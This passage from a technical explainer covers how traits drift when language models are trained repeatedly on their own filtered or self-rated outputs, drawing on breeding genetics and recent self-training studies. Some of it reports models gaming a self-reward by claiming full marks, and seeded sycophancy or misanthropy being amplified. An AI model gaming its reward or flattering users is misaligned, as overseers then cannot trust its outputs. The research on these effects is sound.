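| Measured at the start | Spread, agreement, make-up of the pool | Spread of reward within groups | Prevalence and selective advantage |
| Fitted on earlier runs | Nothing for the central forecast | One constant, from one run | The same constant |
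| Result | Average error of 0.118 | Correlation of 0.79 | Direction of change |
| Baseline | No change, 0.431 | pass@k ceiling, 0.46 | No numerical comparison |

The judge project did not need a fitted constant because it assumed that each round copies the kept answers completely. GRPO takes many small steps, so a developer needs κη to convert the number of steps into an amount of change. The constant has a role similar to realised heritability, and reusing it assumes that it stays the same from run to run. The correlation of 0.79 suggests that this is reasonable for one company's recipe. A developer with a different model or optimiser would need at least one completed run to fit the constant.

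The two forecasts also had different baselines. Assuming no change is a sensible baseline for a side effect, which may not move at all, but it would be a poor one for reward, which training is meant to raise. Reflection AI therefore compared its equation with another way of predicting which components would improve most. Neither project tested both methods on the same runs, so 0.118 and 0.79 cannot show which method is better.

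### Several traits at once

Both projects forecast one trait at a time. Agreement and g each include indirect selection, so a developer could score ten traits, calculate a selection differential for each and forecast them separately.

Such forecasts would leave out any change that reaches a trait through the weights it shares with other traits, as when training on some tasks made Beam ask more questions elsewhere. Predicting these changes requires the G matrix. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation that can include them. In it, an answer's probability grows in proportion to its current probability and a fitness term, with added noise from the choice of prompts and the sampling of batches. The fitness term is the sum of the scores of all the sampled answers, each multiplied by a number K that links the sampled answer to the one whose probability is changing.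 K has the same role as the inner products of gradients in the derivation of the G matrix.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* comes closest to forecasting several traits together. It tracks a range of values in the open model Olmo-3, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health, through the stages of its post-training. Some changed in ways that may have been unintended. For example, safety declined after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. It then tries to predict such changes from the training data and the model before training, partly using the model's internal activity on the data. It neither studies a model trained only on its own filtered outputs nor estimates a G matrix.

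No published experiment appears to have estimated a G matrix for a language model and used it to forecast several unselected traits. A direct test would compare two sets of forecasts for the same kept answers, one from the selection differentials alone and one from Gβ. The traits would have to include some that training copies less well than others, or the two forecasts would agree.

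## Why drift slows, stops or differs between runs over many rounds

The judge project's forecasts held spread and agreement at their first-round values. Both change in a real loop, partly because of the training. Selection reduces the variation it depends on, and chance can make identical runs drift differently. Traits also drift without a filter, and a filter may favour different traits once the model's answers have changed.

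### Selection uses up variation

With a fixed pass/fail filter and exact imitation, all the drift happens in the first round. In the running example, 70% of the 500 correct answers sound confident. A model that reproduces those answers exactly is always right, so every answer passes in the second round, the selection differential is zero and confident tone stays at 70%. The earlier calculation, which multiplied the odds of a confident tone by 7/3 each round, assumed that pass rates stay the same, as they would if the model learned tone but not correctness. Most real models fall between these cases because they become more accurate without becoming perfect, so some drift continues after the first round.

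A filter that keeps the best of several answers can go on selecting until all the answers are alike. If a model exactly imitates the best of six answers to each prompt, each new answer is like the best of six original ones, so the best of six new answers is like the best of 36 original ones. The table shows three rounds of this, using the earlier example in which length has a standard deviation of 80 words and a correlation of 0.25 with the reward model's score. It assumes normally distributed scores and a linear relation between score and length.

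| Rounds | Equivalent to the best of | Mean score | Standard deviation of score | Added length | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 words | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 25 words | 0.16 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.12 | 0.48 | 42 words | 0.12 |
| 3 | 216 | 2.77 | 0.40 | 55 words | 0.10 |

A forecast based on the first round's figures would add about 25 words per round, for a total increase of 76 words after three rounds instead of 55. The drift in length slows because the scores have become more alike. Length still varies almost as much as before, with its standard deviation falling only from 80 to 78 words, so a new filter for brevity would still have plenty of short answers to choose from.

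Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general result. In their loop, a model writes K outputs, a user picks one with a probability proportional to v = e^reward, and the next model imitates the picks exactly. The average of v then rises each round by at least

((K − 1) ÷ K) × Var(v) ÷ (highest v).

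Progress stops only when the outputs no longer differ in reward. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain. Equally rewarded outputs gain probability at the same rate, so they keep their original proportions to one another.

On this account, an unselected trait should end up at its level among the original model's highest-scoring answers. For a pass/fail filter, that is the 70% in the running example. For a ranking filter, the highest-scoring answers may be too rare to sample, so a developer would have to extrapolate from good but lower-scoring ones.

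Breeders also lose variation within a few generations of selection, which they call the Bulmer effect after Michael Bulmer, who described it in 1971. Selected parents resemble one another more than the whole population does, so their breeding values vary less. If a breeder keeps the top fifth of animals for a trait with a heritability of 0.5, and many genes each have a small effect on the trait, genetic variance falls by about 20% in the first generation. It then levels off about 25% below its starting value, because reshuffling the parents' chromosomes creates new differences between siblings every generation.

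Breeders can keep changing a trait for many generations if new variation keeps appearing. In 1896, agronomists at the University of Illinois began selecting one line of maize for high oil content and another for low. After about 100 generations, oil made up roughly 20% of the kernel in the high line, compared with 5% at the start. New combinations of many genes, and probably new mutations, kept supplying that line with variation. The low line came close to zero, so there was almost no oil left to remove.

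A model that imitates its kept answers exactly has no such supply of new variation, and can only write answers that the original model could have written. Ordinary fine-tuning is less exact and may combine habits in new ways, but nothing like Mendel's laws guarantees a minimum amount of new variation each round.

Drift in a trait can also stop while selection continues. The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked levelled off within a few updates, although accuracy kept rising for the rest of the run. The answers still differed in reward, so selection was still acting. The features may have stopped covarying with the reward, or the small penalty for moving away from the initial model may have stopped them from changing further.

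### Collapse onto one strategy

Loss of variation can eventually damage the selected ability as well. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes reinforcement learning runs in which accuracy on competition mathematics improved for a while and then fell abruptly. This happened with GRPO, two of its variants and two versions with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in both Qwen and Phi models.

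The paper explains the collapse in terms of strategies, which are groups of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. It identifies these groups from the inner products of the answers' gradients. On a set of mathematics problems, the groups largely matched solution methods that a person would recognise. According to one theorem, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training will very probably concentrate almost all of the model's probability on a single strategy for each problem.

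Relying on one method does no harm on problems that the method solves, so the explanation for the fall in accuracy depends on a second theorem, that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate across many different problems. Both theorems rest on approximations about step sizes and answer lengths. According to the paper, some runs should escape collapse.

A penalty for diverging from the reference model delays this concentration but may not prevent it. With the usual penalty, the best achievable policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its reference share times e^(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two strategies are equally common in the reference model and have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. The better one gets 73% of the probability when β = 0.1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.01.

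If one solution method tends to produce long, formal answers and another short, casual ones, losing the second method also removes most of the variation in length and tone, even if the filter selects for neither. Later filters would then have little variation to act on, and changing the reward would not quickly restore it.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* keeps several strategies in every batch to prevent collapse. Before training, a language model writes short hints for each problem, with a different method in each hint. The model being trained answers under every hint, and an added term in the training objective keeps any one method from outgrowing the others. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternatives, and the runs did not collapse.

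### Chance and the loss of rare behaviour

Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 independent answers each round, half of all answers sound confident, and tone doesn't affect which answers pass. The confident share of the kept answers will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If the model imitates the kept answers exactly, each round starts from wherever the last one ended, so the deviations accumulate. After ten rounds, the standard deviation is about √10 × 1.6 = 5 points. With only 20 answers kept each round, it would be 32 points.

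A developer who sees a change of 4 points after ten rounds has no good reason to blame the filter, even if the change is far larger than the measurement error, because random drift could also have caused it. Repeating the run would help distinguish the two, since random drift goes in different directions in different runs, whereas selection tends to push all of them the same way.

Chance matters more for rare behaviours. If one answer in 1,000 shows a behaviour, a random set of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If each model exactly imitates the answers it is trained on, a behaviour lost this way never returns. Over ten rounds it would disappear from about 84% of runs. In the remaining 16% it would be, on average, about six times as common as at the start, so the average frequency across all runs would not change.

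This is one cause of model collapse, the loss of variety and quality in models trained repeatedly on generated text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that such models first lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Geneticists have long known that rare gene variants vanish from small populations by chance in the same way.

In reinforcement learning, an action that gains an early lead by chance tends to extend it. Geodesic simulated a model with three possible actions, two of which earned the same high reward. When these two started equally likely, some runs came to strongly favour one and some the other, depending on which the model happened to sample early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the runs more alike.

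The extra factor in Reflection AI's growth equation makes the more common of two equally good behaviours pull further ahead. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers succeed in a confident tone, 10% succeed in a cautious tone and 70% fail. Filtering with exact imitation preserves the two-to-one ratio and ends at 67% confident and 33% cautious. In Geodesic's model, following the average gradient until 99% of answers succeed gives 92.5% confident and 6.5% cautious.

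The end point implied by Ferbach and colleagues' theorem therefore does not apply to GRPO. In a GRPO run, a trait with no effect on reward can take over simply because it was more common at the start or in the first few batches.

### Loops with no filter

Without a filter, training a model on its own samples should have no expected first-order effect on any trait. Of several experiments that repeated this training for many rounds, some found little change and others found large shifts. Most of the differences come from how closely each experiment met the conditions under which the expected first-order effect is zero.

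Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, trained two OLMo-2 models for three rounds, each on a billion tokens generated by the current model. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.4–59.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 65.3 to 63.1–63.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model, depending on which of three prompting methods they used to generate the text. The losses are small for so much training, but the average fell in every round under every setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

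They also tried filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. Training on only the most predictable, middle or least predictable third gave a first-round average between 59.5 and 59.9, compared with 59.5 without a filter. Selecting on a property has little effect on an ability that isn't correlated with it.

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, found much larger changes in the style of smaller, older models. Each model wrote 3,000 texts, trained on them and repeated the process ten times. The figures below are for GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

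| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Em-dashes | +29% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Liu proposes that a feature declines faster the more nested grammatical relations it needs. Across 17 features in five models, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with this depth of nesting and 0.23 with how rare the feature was at the start. A control trained on human text showed no such relation.

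The evidence that depth matters is weaker than the evidence for the shifts. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37 and could have been due to chance. Exclamation marks, which need no grammar, declined more than anything else. Irregular past-tense verbs fell by 52% while regular ones rose by 80%. The two count as different depths, although they play the same role in a sentence.

Liu's loop had no explicit filter, but its sampling settings acted as one. The model sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words more likely by raising each word's probability to the power 1 ÷ 0.9 and rescaling. If a model would otherwise produce a question rather than a statement 10% of the time, sampling at this temperature lowers the share to about 8%. If each round's model exactly imitated its training data, ten rounds would reduce the share to 0.2%. Other settings excluded unlikely words altogether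 and penalised repeated ones, which may partly explain why the vocabulary became more varied.

Sampling settings cannot be the whole explanation, since Liu reports that the relation with depth also held when the model sampled from its unmodified probabilities. The zero result applies to one small step, whereas Liu's models trained on a full pass through a small set of texts at a standard learning rate. After the first few steps the model had changed, so the remaining texts no longer came from the model being trained. Adam also rescales each step. These effects are small in any one step but can add up over thousands, particularly if they favour the same features every round.

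### Restarting from the same model

When each round restarts from the original model, as in STaR, the zero result stops applying after the first round.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) seeded models with one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism called "lucky". They then ran repeated rounds without a filter. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted it as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's level in the fourth round or later.

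Most traits persisted or faded. In one series of 270 trials of models writing free-form documents, only 12 showed amplification. Amplification was also fragile. The lucky trait grew when the initial training set had 24 examples but decayed when it had 26. When the trait grew, the model ended up writing little except lucky emojis. With 250 or 1,000 sampled answers per round, traits stayed about level, in one case for 20 rounds.

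The results make sense if each fresh copy inherits a fraction b of the previous model's difference from the original. After t rounds, b^t of the initial difference remains. With b = 0.95, 60% is left after ten rounds, and with b = 0.5, only 0.1% is left. More training text brings b closer to one, which would explain why larger samples preserved the traits. Traits are amplified only if b is above one, and Roe and colleagues saw amplification only in isolated settings.

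Cognitive scientists have studied the same arrangement in people, calling it iterated learning. One person learns a small artificial language from examples, and the next learns from what the first produces. Learners who start with the same expectations gradually change the language to fit them. Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that if each learner follows Bayes' rule and chooses among explanations in proportion to their probability, the chain ends up reflecting only the learners' shared prior, whatever the first examples were.

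Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume that each learner adopts the single most probable explanation instead of choosing among explanations in proportion to their probability. If the prior gives one style 60% and another 40%, a chain of learners that choose in proportion ends with the first style 60% of the time, while a chain of learners that adopt the most probable explanation can always end with it. A filter rules some explanations out, and the chain then moves towards the most probable of those that remain.

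When a loop restarts training from the original model each round, that model acts as the prior. The theory therefore predicts that a trait added by a small initial training set will fade, as most did in Roe and colleagues' smaller samples. It doesn't predict this for a loop that continues training from the latest model, because the starting point changes along with the outputs.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the effect of filtering separately from that of repeated training. They ran ten rounds with two 7-billion-parameter models, restarting each round. One condition kept all the text, one kept a random 70%, and one kept the best 70% according to a larger model's scores on comprehension tests. They measured compositionality, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

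Without a filter, compositionality rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The same rise and fall occurred when the first training texts were artificially regular, so the early rise did not come only from removing irregularities. Only the quality filter sustained the rise, so discarding 30% of the text does not help unless the choice of what to discard depends on quality. A forecast from the first three rounds of the unfiltered loop would also have wrongly predicted that compositionality would keep rising.

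Roe and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, reliably amplified traits. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. This favoured everything that distinguished the latest model from the original, so the added trait had a positive selection differential. When each round continued from the latest weights, traits such as "lucky" kept growing and sometimes reached an extreme. Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped this growth.

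### When the filter changes with the model

A fixed filter can select for a trait in one round and against it in the next. In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, confident tone was 20 points more common among correct answers than wrong ones on hard prompts, and 10 points less common on easier prompts. The table shows how the covariance between confident tone and the filter's decisions changes as the model improves.

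| | Hard prompts | Easier prompts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass rates of 10% and 50% | +0.018 | −0.025 | −0.007 |
| Later pass rates of 30% and 90% | +0.042 | −0.009 | +0.033 |

Confident tone falls at first and then rises, although neither the filter nor the relation between tone and correctness on any prompt has changed. The trend reverses because the model has learned the easier problems, so the filter now selects mostly among answers to the harder ones.

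A filter that depends on the model's answers changes as the model changes. Suppose a loop filters by majority vote, and the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The wrong answer will win a vote among five samples 68% of the time. Training on the winning answers then makes the error more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes this failure in models that generate their own rewards. It attributes the problem to rewards that are noisy, depend closely on the model's predictions, and tend to overrate wrong answers more than they underrate right ones.

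Sexual selection can produce a related feedback. Ronald Fisher argued in the early twentieth century that if females prefer males with long tails, their offspring will tend to inherit both the long tails and the preference. Selection for long tails then also spreads the preference, which strengthens the selection. In Russell Lande's 1981 mathematical model of this process, the trait and the preference run away together if the genetic covariance between them is strong enough. Otherwise, populations can settle at many different combinations of the two, and which one they reach depends partly on chance.

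When a model judges its own answers, the same weights produce the answers and the ratings, so training can change both. Let P be the selection differential, in standard deviations of the trait, that the judge's preference produces in one round, and suppose each round of training changes P by a fraction c. If the model copies the kept answers exactly and P starts at 0.02, the trait moves as follows over ten rounds.

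| Change in preference per round | Total change in the trait |
|---|---|
| c = −0.3 | 0.06 |
| c = 0, as with a frozen judge | 0.20 |
| c = +0.3 | 0.85 |

A run that began with a preference of −0.02 would move just as far in the opposite direction. With positive feedback, differences too small to measure at the start can therefore produce very different models.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports 60 runs of such a loop. Qwen3.5-2B answered prompts about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas, then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. GRPO used this rating as the answer's reward for 600 updates. The ratings themselves were rewarded only for being valid numbers, so training did not directly encourage higher ones. Any change in how the model rated answers was mainly a side effect of training on its answers, like the change in preference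 in Fisher's account.

All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they all ended somewhat differently. Before training, the model always named itself correctly and denied having feelings. After training, some models claimed human-like feelings, some expressed love for the universe, one spoke as a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say that its answer deserved full marks. Many trained models said yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious are hard to interpret.

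Half the runs used a rating prompt that invited the model to shape itself, and half used one that only asked for a grade. Runs within each half had identical conditions apart from random sampling, so their differences must have started by chance. The results do not establish that a changing judge enlarged those differences, because GRPO reinforces early leads even with a fixed reward, as Geodesic's simulation illustrates. Zhong also describes the work as a toy project. Repeating the 60 runs with ratings from a frozen copy of the original model would test whether the changing judge had an effect.

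The feedback also depends on how much a model's character affects which outputs it prefers. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. Their scores differed, so character training does change how a model judges, but the judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character. For these judges, c may be positive but small. A small c would have little effect over three rounds but considerably more over thirty.

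### What to measure again each round

Because these quantities change during a run, four measurements are worth repeating.

| Measurement | What a change would reveal |
|---|---|
| Pass rate and spread of filter scores for each prompt | Selection is running out of variation, or has moved to harder prompts |
| Selection differential of each trait within prompts | The filter now favours different traits |
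| Trait change in a copy trained on randomly chosen answers | Training shifts the trait whatever the filter selects |
| The judge's scores for a fixed set of old answers | The judge itself has changed |

Only the third measurement requires extra training. A developer who cannot run it every round could repeat it whenever the sampling settings, the number of kept answers or the learning rate changes. None of these measurements predicts random drift in a single run. For that, the developer needs the number of kept answers or, better, several repeated runs.

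*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes another warning sign for reinforcement learning, an index of how similarly the answers in a group would each change the model's output scores. The index is about 1 when the changes are in unrelated directions and equals the number of answers when they are all in the same direction. In the reported runs, it rose above a threshold of 1.013 well before accuracy collapsed.

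### Mixing in outside text

Adding outside text in every round limits drift without removing its cause. Suppose that a share m of the training set always comes from a fixed outside source with trait level T₀, the filter produces the same selection differential S each round, and the model imitates the mixture exactly. The trait level then settles at

T₀ + S × (1 − m) ÷ m.

If S is 5 points and outside text makes up a fifth of the training set, the model ends up 20 points above the outside text. If outside text makes up half, the model ends up 5 points above it. Without outside text, the trait would keep rising by 5 points a round until variation ran out.

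Outside text limits random drift in the same way. With 1,000 kept answers and 250 fixed outside examples per round, the standard deviation for a trait near 50% settles at about 2 points. Without the outside examples, it reaches 5 points after ten rounds and keeps growing. Outside examples can also bring back rare behaviours the model has lost. As Liu recounts, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that accumulating real data alongside generated text can reduce model collapse. Answers from the base model restored variation in the judge project's stalled run for a similar reason.

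Ferbach and colleagues also prove that enough real data keeps a curated loop close to the real distribution. Picking the better of two answers can at most double an output's probability each round. If three quarters of every training set is fixed real text, and the first model matches that text, no output can become more than 1.5 times as likely as it is in the real text. With only half real text, this argument gives no limit.

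But the outside text has its own traits, and the model will move towards them. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the larger OLMo-2 model on a billion tokens of human-curated text instead of its own output, its average benchmark score stayed at 65.3, but its score on general knowledge fell from 63.4 to 59.1 and its score on resolving ambiguous pronouns rose from 79.4 to 81.3.
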